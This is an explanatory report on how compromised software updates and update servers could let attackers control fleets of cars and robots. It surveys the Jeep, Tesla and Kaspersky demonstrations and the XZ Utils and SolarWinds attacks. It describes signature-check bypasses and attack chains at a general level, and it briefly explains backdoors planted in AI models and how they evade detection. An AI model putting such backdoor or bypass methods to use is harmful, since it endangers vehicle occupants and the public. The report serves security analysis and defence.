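# Compromised Software Updates as a Way to Attack Fleets of Autonomous Vehicles and Machines

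## How a fleet receives its software and where the path can be compromised

Manufacturers keep updating the software in cars, delivery robots, drones and many industrial machines after the sale. The update channel is the whole path each new version takes from the developer's code to the copy installed on the device. A fleet is all the devices that take software or commands from one operator or manufacturer. Anyone who controls the update channel can change how the whole fleet behaves, and the owners are unlikely to notice because altered software arrives the same way as legitimate software. Security specialists classify this as a software supply chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or a supplier they already trust.

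A modern car contains a network of small computers called electronic control units (ECUs), each running a function such as braking or steering. Advanced models have more than 100 of them, according to *zk-ScalHard* (Tangade, Pambhar and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for authenticating cars to their update servers. The units exchange commands over an internal network, the CAN bus. One of them, the telematics unit, connects the car to the manufacturer's servers over the mobile network. An update delivered over this connection, without a workshop visit, is called an over-the-air update.

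### From source code to a signed file

When a manufacturer wants to correct a fault in one model's braking software, the work often starts at another company. *Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, 2016), a design for protecting car updates, describes how a manufacturer buys its control units from a direct supplier, which may hand parts of the job to a second supplier, which may in turn use a third. The direct supplier maintains the unit's software and delivers it to the manufacturer, which may never receive the source code and so can end up approving a program that its own engineers have not read.

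A build system, the set of computers that turns source code into the program that ships, then produces a single file, called the image, with everything the braking unit needs to run. Software like this, which is stored in a device and runs its hardware, is called firmware. Before releasing the image, the company has to mark it so that the car can tell it from any other file. This is called code signing, and it relies on two calculations.

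A hash is a short number of fixed length, computed from the whole file by a method that makes it practically impossible to find another file with the same hash. A digital signature is another number, computed from the hash using a secret number called the signing key. The manufacturer keeps the signing key and puts a matching public number in every device, which lets the device check signatures but not make them.

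A toy example shows how a robot checks a signed update. A delivery robot's update file contains a top speed of 6 km/h and two other values, 2 and 9. To compute the toy hash, add the first number, twice the second and three times the third, which gives 37, then divide by 33 and keep the remainder, 4. The manufacturer signs the file by raising 4 to the power of its signing key, 7, and dividing the result (16,384) by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The robot holds only the public numbers 3 and 33. It raises 16 to the 3rd power (4,096) and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. This matches the hash it computes from the file, so it installs the update.

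Now an attacker on the network changes the top speed from 6 to 20 and passes the file on with the old signature. The robot computes 20 + 4 + 27 = 51, remainder 18, but the signature still yields 4, so the robot rejects the file. To get it accepted, the attacker would need a signature that yields 18. That signature is 6, which anyone holding the key 7 can compute quickly. With numbers this small, an attacker could also find it by trying every possibility, but real keys in this scheme, called RSA, are hundreds of digits long, which makes that infeasible.

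A valid signature shows that a holder of the key approved exactly this file, but no check in the car can establish whether the file does what its developers intended.

### From the server to the control unit

The signed image goes to a server. *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021), a document from the body that writes the internet's technical standards, recommends that the firmware's author have no permission to upload it to the server or start the update. The author instead passes the firmware to the operator of the devices, who decides whether to deploy it. The image comes with a manifest, a small signed file that records details such as which devices the image is for and its place in the sequence of versions.

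Next, the operator's system works out which vehicles should get the update. In the Uptane design, as Tangade and colleagues describe it, each control unit reports the hash of the firmware it is running and signs the report. A central computer in the car bundles the reports and sends them to the server. The bundle is 98.6 kilobytes for a car with 100 units. The server compares the reports with its inventory to select the images. The car either polls the server for updates or receives a notice from it.

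The telematics unit downloads the image and passes it along the internal network to the braking unit. The checks that follow, as Moran lists them, are whether the author is trusted, whether the file has changed on the way, whether it is meant for this device, and whether it is older than the version already running. The last check matters because an old version carries a valid signature. Without the check, an attacker who cannot forge anything could return a car to software with a known vulnerability.

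According to *Automotive HSMs* (Medam and Bruce, 2026), these checks run in current cars in a hardware security module, an isolated part of the unit's chip. The module stores the keys where the main processor can't reach them and never releases them. It also keeps a version counter in tamper-resistant memory, which lets it refuse outdated firmware.

Installing an update requires a restart, and some makers also require the owner to start the installation. BMW Group's *10 million and counting* (2024) describes upgrades that arrive over the air and that the customer then launches. Moran requires that a power cut during installation not disable the device, which in practice means keeping a working older image or a way to fetch a new one. When the unit restarts, it goes through a chain of checks called secure boot, in which a small program in unchangeable memory verifies the signature on the next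 program before running it, that program verifies the one after, and so on up to the braking software.

### Weak points and the people who can reach them

An annex to UN Regulation 155, the international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, is the closest thing to an official list of weak points. EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database, has the full text. For software in general, SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, part of a framework for securing software production, gives a real case for most of the steps. The table follows the path of the braking update.

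| Point on the path | What a compromise there achieves | Who is well placed |
|---|---|---|
| Source code, at the manufacturer or a supplier | Harmful code enters early and receives a genuine signature | Supplier, insider, intruder using a developer's account |
| Build system | The shipped program differs from the source that reviewers saw | Patient outside intruder, including a state; administrator |
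| Signing key | The attacker's own file passes the signature check | Insider with access to the key; intruder who copies it |
| Update server | Chosen vehicles get old software, the wrong software or none | Insider with administrator rights; outside intruder |
| Delivery network | Updates arrive late or never; alteration fails if the car checks | Whoever controls the mobile network |
| Check in the device | Unapproved software gets in | Anyone who can study a purchased car; supplier of the part |

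The upper rows are the hardest to deal with. Regulation 155 lists separately the case in which someone manipulates the software before the update process begins, "although the update process is intact". SLSA's example is SolarWinds, a software vendor where an attacker's implant added malicious behaviour during each build. Everything after that point worked as designed. Kuppusamy and colleagues reasonably put attacks on the build system outside the scope of Uptane and refer to other work on the problem, but this means that even a car with an excellent update check still depends on the security of the computers upstream of it.

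An insider can misuse legitimate access to compromise an update without breaking in. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* defines this threat as an authorised individual introducing an unauthorised change. It gives the example of a contractor at the cryptocurrency service SushiSwap who had access to the code and added a change that sent funds to the contractor's own account. According to SLSA, review by a second person could have caught the change. Regulation 155's list of threats begins with staff who abuse their privileges on the manufacturer's servers. Tangade and colleagues assume that an attacker at the update server, either an outsider or an insider with administrator rights, wants to forge credentials for the entire fleet.

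The number of people in that position is growing. Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles*, note that third parties now stay in continuous contact with the manufacturer to operate over-the-air updates. A government could also order a manufacturer or supplier under its jurisdiction to ship a particular change, which would not require a break-in.

Kuppusamy and colleagues rank attackers' aims by impact: reading updates, denying updates, stopping functions, and taking control. Some attacks need no signing key, because the files the attacker sends already carry valid signatures. Someone who controls only the network can keep sending a car the last version it already knows, so that it never receives a fix, or send different control units different sets of updates, so that they install versions that do not work together. Medam and Bruce, who give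 much of their attention to the chip, acknowledge that strong process controls make a compromise of servers or suppliers less likely but do not rule it out.

### Updates, commands and changed settings

News reports often confuse software updates with other ways of changing what a machine does from a distance, such as remote commands. An update replaces the machine's program until the next update. A remote command leaves the program unchanged but has an immediate effect, such as unlocking a door, starting charging or preventing the machine from starting. Because no new software arrives, the checks on updates don't apply, and the fleet is protected by control over who can log in to the system that issues commands. Regulation 155 accordingly lists the manipulation of remote keys, immobilisers and charging points under a different heading from attacks on updates.

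The third way is to alter the settings that an unchanged program reads. The regulation's examples are brake data and the threshold at which an airbag deploys. This method overlaps with altering the software through an update, because UN Regulation No 156 (2021), the companion rule on software updates, counts a change of configuration parameters as part of a software update, and Moran's architecture can deliver settings and network credentials by the same route as firmware. A car's designers decide whether it requires a signature for a new brake setting. Attackers can also combine these methods, as researchers did in demonstrations on a Jeep and a Tesla, where altered firmware let them send commands on the CAN bus.

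A company can replace model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how an AI model behaves, without changing the surrounding program, just as it can with settings. But nobody can judge a model by reading its weights the way an engineer can judge whether an airbag threshold is sensible, and this difference matters for security.

Such changes already reach cars in large numbers. In April 2026 GM announced that about 4 million vehicles in the United States were eligible to receive Google's Gemini as their voice assistant. The Next Web's *GM brings Google Gemini to four million vehicles* reports that Gemini replaces Google Assistant and arrives through Google's Play Store. The assistant does not steer the car, but the update route belongs partly to Google. Where a model runs on its supplier's servers, the supplier can replace it without sending the car anything.

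### One action, millions of vehicles

An attacker who tampers with cars by hand must repeat the work for each one, but a compromised update can reach a whole fleet with no more work than reaching one vehicle. Ford (2026) announced in February a single over-the-air fix for about 4,380,609 vehicles in the United States, available to most of them from 17 March and due to reach all of them by May. It corrected a safety-related module that could cut off a trailer's stop lamps and turn signals and, on some versions, its brakes. BMW Group said in October 2024 that it could update more than nine million vehicles worldwide over the air, and that these updates could cover the entire vehicle software. Jalopnik's *Automakers Are Changing How They Roll Out Over-The-Air Updates* gives a much larger figure of over 450 million connected vehicles at the end of 2025, but makers cannot necessarily reprogram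 the brakes of every connected car remotely.

An update does not always reach a whole fleet at once. Ford's schedule ran over weeks, and BMW's customers choose when to install. A malicious update would take effect just as gradually unless the attacker could also change the schedule or had programmed the harmful behaviour to start on a set date. A remote command needs no installation and can take effect within seconds on every car that is online.

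Manufacturers have reason to keep the update channel despite these risks, because cars last for 10 to 20 years. Medam and Bruce argue that software flaws are inevitable over that time, realistically including one that lets an outsider run code on at least one control unit. A car that can no longer be updated keeps its flaws, and attackers can still reach them if it stays online. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating* (2026), the Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, includes cybersecurity and vehicle safety among the purposes of updates. Regulation 155 includes blocking updates in its list of attacks.

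Returning to workshop updates would give limited protection, because dealers also download their files from the manufacturer's repository. A bad image would still reach vehicles, though more slowly, and good updates would be delayed too. S&P Global's *Automotive over-the-air (OTA) updates landscape* (2026) finds that updates which need a service centre, a USB drive or an SD card succeed on a smaller share of the fleet. By 10 March 2026, the United States had seen 24 software recalls that year, according to AutoSoftToday's *Software Recall Statistics* (2026). Manufacturers handled half of them over the air, and that half covered 85% of the 6.4 million vehicles affected. Ford's trailer recall would account for about two thirds of those vehicles, so the percentage reflects a few big manufacturers more than the industry as a whole. Still, without over-the-air updates, several million owners would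 have had to book an appointment, and some would never have done so.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

The public evidence on this danger comes in several kinds, none of which can replace the others. Researchers who attack a vehicle they own can prove that a particular route works on a particular model with a particular level of access. They can seldom show that it would work on the whole fleet, because that would require testing the manufacturer's servers, which is usually a crime without permission. Attacks through updates to ordinary computers show what intruders do once inside a vendor and how long they go unnoticed, but applying this to vehicles requires arguing that carmakers' systems are similar enough. Attacks on fleets in use are the most direct evidence but the hardest to examine, because the operator holds the logs.

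Accidental faulty updates show how fast a bad file spreads and how long recovery takes. An attack would probably do more harm, because the engineers responsible for these accidents were trying to repair the damage and an attacker would not be. Traffic simulations can estimate effects that nobody would test on a real road, but the estimates depend on assumptions about how many cars stop and where. An analysis of a defence shows what the design withstands if engineers build it as specified. Audits and surveys give some idea of whether they did, though they often rely on the companies' own accounts.

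A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition its author chose. Researchers can test detection methods by planting backdoors themselves and counting how many the methods miss. They cannot count the misses in a model already in use, because they do not know whether someone else has planted a backdoor in it.

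## Researchers' demonstrations on cars and robots

To find out whether someone could take over a car, researchers usually buy one and try. Their published accounts cover the same five facts, with varying completeness: what access the researchers started with, what they could control, which check was missing, how many vehicles were exposed, and how the manufacturer repaired the fault. Researchers usually depend on the manufacturer for the last two, and some manufacturers have provided neither.

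### A workshop device that could infect every car

In 2010 a team from the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, showed that a person connected to a car's CAN bus could override the driver's control of the brakes and engine. Critics replied that anyone with that much access could simply cut the brake lines. A year later, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues examined whether an attacker could gain such access without touching the car (*Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*).

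The researchers worked with two moderately priced sedans of the same model, of which the manufacturer had built between 100,000 and 200,000 that year. They assumed that an attacker could buy the same model and study its parts but had no inside information. Every route they developed gave them control of the whole car: a doctored CD, a phone paired with the car over Bluetooth, a call to the car's built-in mobile phone, and the device that mechanics plug in to diagnose faults and install firmware. The telematics unit, which handled the phone calls, required callers to authenticate themselves, but a programming error made it accept some wrong answers, so a persistent caller would get through after about 128 calls on average. The CD player contained a leftover function for installing firmware from a disc, which the team believed the manufacturer did not know about.

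The paperback-sized device that mechanics plug into cars matters most for fleets. It worked with every current model from the same manufacturer. Dealers connected it to the workshop's Wi-Fi, and it accepted commands from any computer on that network without authentication. The team found that an intruder on the network could install malicious software on the device, which would then infect each car a mechanic plugged it into. They wrote and tested such a program, then extended it to spread by itself to other devices in range. If one workshop lent its device to another, the infection would go with it. Once in a car, the software could wait until a set date to act.

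An intruder could carry out the attack from a distance. The dealership's Windows computers control the device, and some manufacturers require those computers to be online, so the intruder could start by breaking into one with the ordinary methods used against office computers. The team rated the effort of developing this attack as low.

This attack compromises the last step of the update channel, in a car that receives no over-the-air updates. The mechanics' device is the legitimate tool for installing firmware, and the attacker does not have to target the manufacturer. The number of cars the attack would reach depends on how many visit an infected workshop, which the team did not estimate.

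The researchers tested whether one person could act on several cars at once. They compromised two cars more than 1,000 miles apart and had both respond to a single command. For safety, the command only made the audio systems chime. They mentioned the possibility of infecting large numbers of cars and disabling the brakes at speed, but called such threats "highly speculative" because nobody had any experience of them. Theft seemed more plausible to them, and they built working software that unlocked the car, started the engine and bypassed the immobiliser so that an unskilled accomplice could drive it off.

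Nearly all the flaws were at the boundaries between code written by different organisations. The team found no fault in the supplier's modem software in the telematics unit, for example, but whoever wrote the code around it had misunderstood how large its messages could be. Manufacturers without their suppliers' source code could hardly have found such mismatches. Checkoway and colleagues reported the flaws to industry and government, and wrote that many "have or will soon be addressed". They did not name the manufacturer or say whether cars already on the road were repaired.

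### The Jeep and its USB sticks

Carmakers kept objecting that researchers needed physical access to a car, including after Valasek and Miller controlled a Ford and a Toyota through a cable. "We figured we'd have to show them you can do it remotely," Miller said in Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015), they used an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee, which they could reach anywhere in the United States with only a device on Sprint's mobile network. Valasek, in Pittsburgh, confirmed that he could connect to the Jeep in St Louis.

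The Jeep lacked two checks. First, the head unit, the computer behind the central screen, had a communications port that accepted commands from unauthenticated sources. Fiat Chrysler had left it open unintentionally, as its American arm, FCA US (2015), told the regulator. Second, the separate chip that sent messages on the CAN bus did not check new firmware for a digital signature. The head unit could not send those messages itself, but it could install firmware on the chip. The researchers used this update mechanism to install a version that passed on their commands, which gave them access to the brakes.

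Valasek and Miller demonstrated the hack with a journalist from *Wired* magazine, who had agreed to drive the car. *More disturbing details about the Jeep hack* (Levin, 2015) describes how they disabled the transmission on an interstate highway near St Louis as a lorry came up behind. The most dangerous effects, disabling the brakes and turning the steering wheel fully, were harder to produce because they required diagnostic commands, which most control units ignore above about 5 to 10 miles per hour. The researchers thought an attacker might be able to remove this limit.

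The Toyota braked when the researchers sent it enough false messages imitating its collision-prevention system. When they tried this on the Jeep, its brake unit detected that the false messages contradicted the genuine ones and switched collision prevention off. The researchers got round this type of safeguard in the steering, but again only at low speed.

According to Fiat Chrysler's US subsidiary, FCA US, a contractor found the open port in a test in January 2014, and new cars had a fix from July 2014. The fix for cars already sold came out on 16 July 2015, nine months after the researchers' first report to the company and a few weeks before they were due to present their work at a conference. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked for a safety recall on 21 July, the day *Wired* published its article.

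The company agreed but never accepted that the flaw was a legal defect. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) states that exploiting the flaw had required extensive knowledge, a long time and "physical access to a subject vehicle". This is true of the research, since the two men needed a Jeep to study, but misleading about the attack, which required no physical contact with the target.

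Owners could download the update to a USB stick, wait for the company to mail them one, or go to a dealer. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 537,305 of 1,416,376 vehicles (38%) as remedied in the company's first report, in October 2015. The share reached 68% in the January 2016 report and 98.6% in the July 2017 report. These figures include vehicles that a dealer inspected and found to need no repair.

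Sprint blocked the port on its network, so the cars did not stay open to attack from across the country for those two years. It finished a trial in one market on 22 July 2015 and extended the block nationwide the next day, and owners did not have to do anything. After that, an attacker had to be close to an unrepaired car. FCA US estimated the range at about 30 metres and said the risk affected about 3% of owners, those who subscribed to the car's Wi-Fi hotspot. NHTSA opened an investigation to check whether the remedy worked (*ODI Resume*, 2015) and closed it in January 2016. According to Claims Journal (2016), the agency concluded that the recall had fixed the vulnerability.

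### Tesla and the signature check

In September 2016 a team from Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese internet company Tencent, took remote control of a Tesla Model S, both parked and moving. *Free-Fall*, by Nie, Liu and Du, describes a chain of flaws that began in the car's web browser. The team needed the browser to load a page they controlled, for instance over their own Wi-Fi network. From there they reached the gateway, the control unit that connects the car's screen to its CAN bus, and installed their own firmware on it.

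The gateway checked new firmware only with a checksum, a number calculated from the file like the hash in the delivery robot example, but without a signature. A checksum reveals accidental damage, but anyone who alters the file can calculate a new one to match. Once the team controlled the gateway, they could open the boot while the car was moving. At low speed they could also disable the stability control unit, which left the driver without power assistance for steering and braking.

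*Tesla Gateway ECU Vulnerability*, by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, lists every earlier firmware version with the browser enabled as affected but does not give the number of cars. CISA judged that a working attack would be difficult to build because it required a compromised browser, a way to gain higher privileges and custom firmware.

Tesla sent out an over-the-air update on 18 September 2016, ten days after the team reported the flaws. The update fixed those flaws and introduced code signing. The small control units could not easily check signatures themselves, so the gateway verifies the program that performs the update, and that program then verifies the firmware for each unit before installing it. According to Electrek, JB Straubel, then Tesla's chief technology officer, said that checking firmware cryptographically was something the company had "wanted to do for a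 while".

Tesla responded much faster than Fiat Chrysler, but the delivery method explains only part of the difference. Fiat Chrysler released its update nine months after the researchers first contacted it and eighteen months after its own contractor had found the port, so much of the delay came before anyone needed a USB stick. The delivery method mattered once the update was out, and three months later fewer than four in ten of the Jeeps had it. Neither Nie and colleagues nor CISA reported what share of Teslas had installed the 2016 update, so the ten days measure how fast Tesla responded, not how fast the whole fleet became safe. In both cases, the fastest protection was a single central action that required little or nothing of the owners. An attacker at the same central point would have the same advantage, which is why Tesla's signature check matters so much.

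In *New Car Hacking Research* (2017), Keen Security Lab announced that it had bypassed Tesla's code signing check and again achieved remote control of arbitrary units on the CAN bus, this time on several models. It demonstrated this by making a Model X perform a light show. According to the lab, Tesla confirmed the flaws and corrected them over the air in July 2017, after which most active cars had the new firmware. The lab's short statement does not explain how the bypass worked, so readers cannot tell from it whether Tesla had designed the check badly or made a mistake in programming it.

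In 2023, David Berard and Vincent Dehors of the French security company Synacktiv reported another such flaw in the gateway through Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers win prizes for attacks on current products. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Model 3 Gateway Firmware Signature Validation Bypass Vulnerability* (2023) attributes the flaw to the way the update process handled errors. An attacker who exploited this fault could bypass the signature check and run code on the gateway. The attacker first needed privileged access to the car's infotainment system, so the flaw would have been one step in a longer attack. Tesla received the report on 30 March 2023 and fixed the flaw in its 2023.12 release. The public advisory, published on 18 July, does not give the number of affected cars or describe any effect on driving.

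The Tesla cases from 2016 to 2023 show that code signing removes an easy route, but attackers can still target the program that checks the signatures. Tesla put this check in the gateway, so a single mistake there could undo the protection for every unit behind it. Tesla could correct each mistake quickly because it could update the gateway over the air.

### Control through the manufacturer's servers

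The Jeep and Model S demonstrations started from the car, but in March 2017 Jason Hughes, a Tesla owner who sold parts from salvaged Teslas, started from Tesla's network. According to Electrek's *The Big Tesla Hack*, he combined several small flaws until he could download a copy of the software for Mothership, the server Tesla uses to exchange commands and diagnostic data with its cars. He then found a flaw in Mothership that let him authenticate as any car in the fleet by supplying its identification number, which he could look up in a Tesla database.

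Hughes only sent remote commands, so the code signing Tesla had introduced six months earlier did not stop him. He emailed his findings to Tesla's head of software security, Aaron Sigel, who called him within minutes. During the call, Hughes asked for the number of a car near Sigel in California. From his home in North Carolina, he then moved that car using Summon, a feature that lets owners move an empty car a few dozen feet. The harm he could have done depended on the commands the cars accepted at the time. An intruder could do far more harm with a fleet that accepts a destination and drives there by itself.

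Tesla fixed the main fault within a few hours and the rest of the chain within days. It paid Hughes $50,000, several times its official maximum. This account comes mainly from Hughes, who published an annotated copy of his report, and from Electrek. Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, was able to confirm one part himself. At the time, he gave Hughes the number of his own Model S, and Hughes told him exactly where it was. Electrek does not quote Tesla confirming the claim that Hughes had access to the whole fleet, although the size of the reward makes it credible that the fault was serious.

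That July, before the public knew about Hughes, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told a meeting of American state governors that a "fleet-wide hack" was one of the biggest concerns for autonomous vehicles. He suggested that someone might send every autonomous Tesla to Rhode Island as a prank. He wanted to make such an attack "basically impossible" and to give passengers a button that would cut the link to the servers and that no software could override.

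Musk also said that Tesla protected some systems with separate encryption so that an intruder in the car could not take control of the powertrain or brakes. At about the same time, Keen Security Lab claimed arbitrary control over the car's units, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's statement. The lab's published account is too brief to show whether those units included the brakes.

In February 2026 Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee, which was considering rules for autonomous vehicles. When senators asked whether anyone had been able to take control of Tesla's vehicles, he said "the answer is simply no". Electrek's *Tesla exec tells Congress ‘no one has ever’ taken control* called this false and cited Hughes and Keen Security Lab. It also acknowledged that there was no evidence of a malicious takeover and that Tesla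 had greatly improved its security since 2017.

The Keen Security Lab case is enough to show that Electrek is right about the history, since Tesla repaired the flaws and CISA stated that an attacker could control the car's software and driving functions remotely. Moravy told the committee that the driving controls now sit in a central layer that nobody can reach from outside the vehicle. The cases from 2016 and 2017 cannot refute that claim because they concern older designs, but a good record so far does not confirm it either. An independent test of the current design would be better evidence, and Moravy did not cite one in the remarks that Electrek quotes.

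Researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky came closest to attacking a whole fleet through its update channel. They started with only internet access, in an audit of one manufacturer's public services and its contractor's systems. Kaspersky's *Grand theft telematics* (2025) reports that a previously unknown flaw in a contractor's wiki, a website where staff share documents, gave them a list of users and scrambled passwords. Some of the passwords were weak enough to guess, and these gave the researchers access to a fault-tracking system that held configuration details of the manufacturer's telematics servers. A badly configured firewall and another contractor's stored login details then gave them full control of those servers.

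From there the researchers could send a firmware update command and install modified firmware on a car's telematics unit. That gave them access to the CAN bus, and through it to the engine and transmission. Kaspersky says an attacker could have forced a gear change or switched off the engine while someone was driving, in any of that manufacturer's connected vehicles.

Kaspersky blames weak passwords, the lack of two-factor authentication, exposed web services and unencrypted data, all of which are faults in servers outside the car. It doesn't say whether the telematics unit checked signatures, but since the unit accepted modified firmware, either it had no check or the check failed. Kaspersky's recommendation that telematics units verify that commands are authentic also suggests this. A sound signature check in the unit would have stopped the modified firmware even with every server compromised,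 unless the intruders had also obtained the signing key.

The public account of this case is a press release from a company that sells security services. It omits the names of the manufacturer and contractors, the number of vehicles, how many cars the researchers altered, and whether anyone repaired the faults. The individual failures are ordinary, which makes the account plausible, but an outsider cannot check it.

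### From a few cars to a fleet

In each of these cases, researchers acted on far fewer cars than they or others considered exposed.

| Demonstration | Cars the researchers acted on | Cars considered exposed | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed sedan, 2011 | Two | 100,000 to 200,000 of that model built in one year | Checkoway and colleagues' production figure |
| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | One | About 1.4 million of several models | FCA US's recall |
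| Tesla Model S, 2016 | Two versions of the model | All on older firmware with the browser enabled | CISA |
| Several Tesla models, 2017 | Not stated | No number | Keen Security Lab |
| Tesla's server, 2017 | A few | The whole fleet | Hughes, through Electrek |
| Tesla Model 3, 2023 | Not stated | No number | Zero Day Initiative |
| Unnamed manufacturer, 2025 | Not stated | All its connected vehicles | Kaspersky's press release |

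Only the Jeep has an official count, and the researchers' own estimate shows how inaccurate an outsider's figure can be. Valasek and Miller scanned the mobile network without breaking into anything and found 2,695 vehicles that answered, 21 of them more than once. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking the fish they catch, releasing them and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. The fewer marked fish they find, the higher the estimate. The researchers' formula subtracts one from the number of vehicles found, squares the result and divides it by the number of repeats minus two, which gives 2,694 × 2,694 ÷ 19, or about 382,000. With the margin of error, the range was 292,000 to 471,000.

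The recall covered about three times the upper figure. The researchers had warned that their scan did not quite meet the method's assumptions. The figures also measure different things, because the recall included every vehicle with either of two radio models, whether or not it was switched on and reachable during the scan.

How well an attack carries over to other models seems to depend on which software they share. The Jeep's flaw also affected Ram pickups, Chrysler saloons and the Dodge Viper because Fiat Chrysler used the same radios in all of them. Harman, which made those radios, also supplied units to Volkswagen, Audi and Bentley. According to CIO's *Feds say only Chryslers were vulnerable to hacks via radio*, NHTSA, relying on information from Harman and Audi, reported that the Audi and Bentley units lacked the flaw because their hardware and software were different. Audi added that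 it kept the mobile connection on a separate module, with a gateway between the car's networks. Checkoway and colleagues saw significant evidence that some attacks would work on several models from the same manufacturer, but they could not test this properly.

Successful demonstrations also give a biased picture of cars in general. Valasek and Miller compared the designs of many vehicles in 2014 and listed the Jeep among the three that looked like the best targets. Researchers who find no way into a car are less likely to publish, so the published cases can't provide an estimate of what share of models is vulnerable.

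The demonstrations are even weaker evidence of how likely a real attack is. NHTSA looked for evidence of real attacks when it investigated the Jeep recall. A copy of its closing summary, *Ram Defect Investigation RQ15004*, lists 30 reports from owners who suspected hacking. Owners submitted 26 of them after the *Wired* article appeared. Most concerned the radio, navigation or air conditioning, and the agency confirmed none. This is fairly good evidence that nobody was crashing Jeeps remotely before the repair, but much weaker evidence that nobody had gained access, because owners would have had nothing to report if an intruder only tracked a car's position or was waiting to act.

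The effort an attack requires gives some protection, but that effort shrinks as researchers publish their work. The Jeep paper took three years, including several weeks on the chip that controlled access to the CAN bus. But the parking unit used the same type of processor, so the two men could reuse the tools they had already written. They had also published an earlier set of tools, funded by the US military's research agency DARPA, to help others enter the field. NHTSA uses those tools for testing.

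All these demonstrations concerned passenger cars, so applying them to delivery robots, drones or walking robots requires some inference. Such machines also contain small computers that run firmware, and many take updates or commands over a wireless link, so they could lack the same checks. The Jeep's control units ignored the most dangerous commands when the car was moving faster than walking or cycling speed, which protected the people inside. A robot that works next to people can hurt someone at walking pace, and it has no driver to step on the brake, though a small robot is much lighter than a car and would usually do less damage in a collision. The empty Tesla that Hughes moved from another state is the closest of these cases to a robot under a stranger's control. Only a test of a particular robot, or disclosure by its manufacturer, can establish whether it verifies the firmware that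 reaches its motors.

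## Attacks that came through ordinary software updates

Criminals and state-backed hackers have used software updates to break into ordinary computers for years. Unlike the researchers who took over cars, they don't stop at one or two machines or tell the manufacturer. Investigators have reconstructed several of these attacks in enough detail to measure how far a bad update spreads and how long it goes unnoticed. The attackers got into the update process at different points, from the people who write the code to the company that hosts the download.

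### A maintainer with the right to publish

XZ Utils is a free data compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* traces the attack on it to late 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan first appeared. In the summer of 2022, according to Kaspersky, Jia Tan and two other invented identities pressed the program's creator, Lasse Collin, to hand the project over. Jia Tan spent about two years building credibility with useful contributions and gained the authority to publish new versions. Feross Aboukhadijeh, the head of the security company Socket, told Duo that the attacker was the person "legitimately authorized to publish". Jia Tan was therefore an insider, but had apparently taken on the work in order to misuse it.

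The backdoor was in two versions of XZ Utils, which ZeroSecurity's *Critical Alert CVE-2024-3094 Issued for XZ Utils* (2024) dates to 24 February and 9 March 2024. It interfered with SSH, the standard program for logging in to a Linux computer remotely. Andres Freund, a software engineer, noticed that logins on a pre-release version of Debian Linux were using too much of the processor, and that a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He first suspected Debian's own copy of XZ, then found that the fault came from the XZ project itself. He reported it on 29 March, 34 days after the first compromised version, in a message to a security mailing list, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), in which he said he was not a security researcher.

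Most of the malicious code was in the project's public source code, disguised as test data. Another part was only in the release file that Linux distributors download, so people reading the public code would not have seen it. Freund considered whether someone had hacked the maintainer's computer but thought this less likely, because the maintainer had discussed supposed fixes with other developers over several weeks.

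Most of the Linux versions that had adopted the backdoored releases of XZ Utils were pre-release versions, and nobody has reported a victim. CISA's *Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library, CVE-2024-3094* (2024) advised users to go back to an earlier version. In August 2025, *Persistent Risk* (2025), by the security company Binarly, reported that copies of the backdoor were still online in Docker images, which are ready-made software bundles that developers download and build on. The Hacker News (2025) counted 12 affected Debian images, plus others that developers had built from them. Debian's maintainers had left theirs up as a "historical curiosity" because they considered an attack through them extremely unlikely, but Binarly thought the risk was significant.

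An attacker can reach a free software project's users without years of preparation. On 31 March 2026, an attacker added a malicious component to two releases of axios, a widely used JavaScript package, which stayed available for about three hours. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), from Google, links the attack to North Korea. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), also from Google, reports growing activity against the public repositories from which developers take such packages. A supplier that builds a control unit's software partly from free components takes on the same risk.

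### Code added before the signature

Attackers altered the build system of SolarWinds, an American company that makes Orion, a program large organisations use to monitor their networks. They added malicious code before SolarWinds signed the software, so the update passed signature checks on customers' computers.

According to Krebs on Security (2020), about 33,000 of SolarWinds' more than 300,000 customers used Orion, and the company told the US financial regulator that fewer than 18,000 of them might have installed the altered version. The attackers sent out the malicious updates between March and June 2020, SecurityWeek reports, and the US government later identified about 100 companies and nine federal agencies that they had gone on to target. Reuters' *IT firm at centre of global hack says fewer than 18,000 customers* described the attackers as suspected Russian hackers who had spied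 unnoticed for almost nine months.

Few of the 18,000 suffered a break-in. WHYY's *A 'worst nightmare' cyberattack* reports that the attackers could communicate only with customers who had installed the update on a network with an internet connection. The attackers then chose whom to pursue among those customers. SolarWinds objects in *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* that the press used 18,000 as the number of hacked customers, when the company estimated fewer than 100. The company is right about the harm done, but 18,000 is closer to the number of customers the attackers could have harmed, even after subtracting those who never installed the update or were offline.

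The security company FireEye discovered the malicious code. It had announced an intrusion into its own systems five days before SolarWinds's disclosure. SolarWinds had received a warning about a different weakness a year earlier. The Hacker News (2020) reports that a researcher, Kumar, found a company server with a trivial password, to which an outsider might have uploaded a fake Orion update. SolarWinds corrected this in November 2019. A fake file on that server would probably have lacked the company's signature, so the attack on the build system was harder to carry out and harder to detect.

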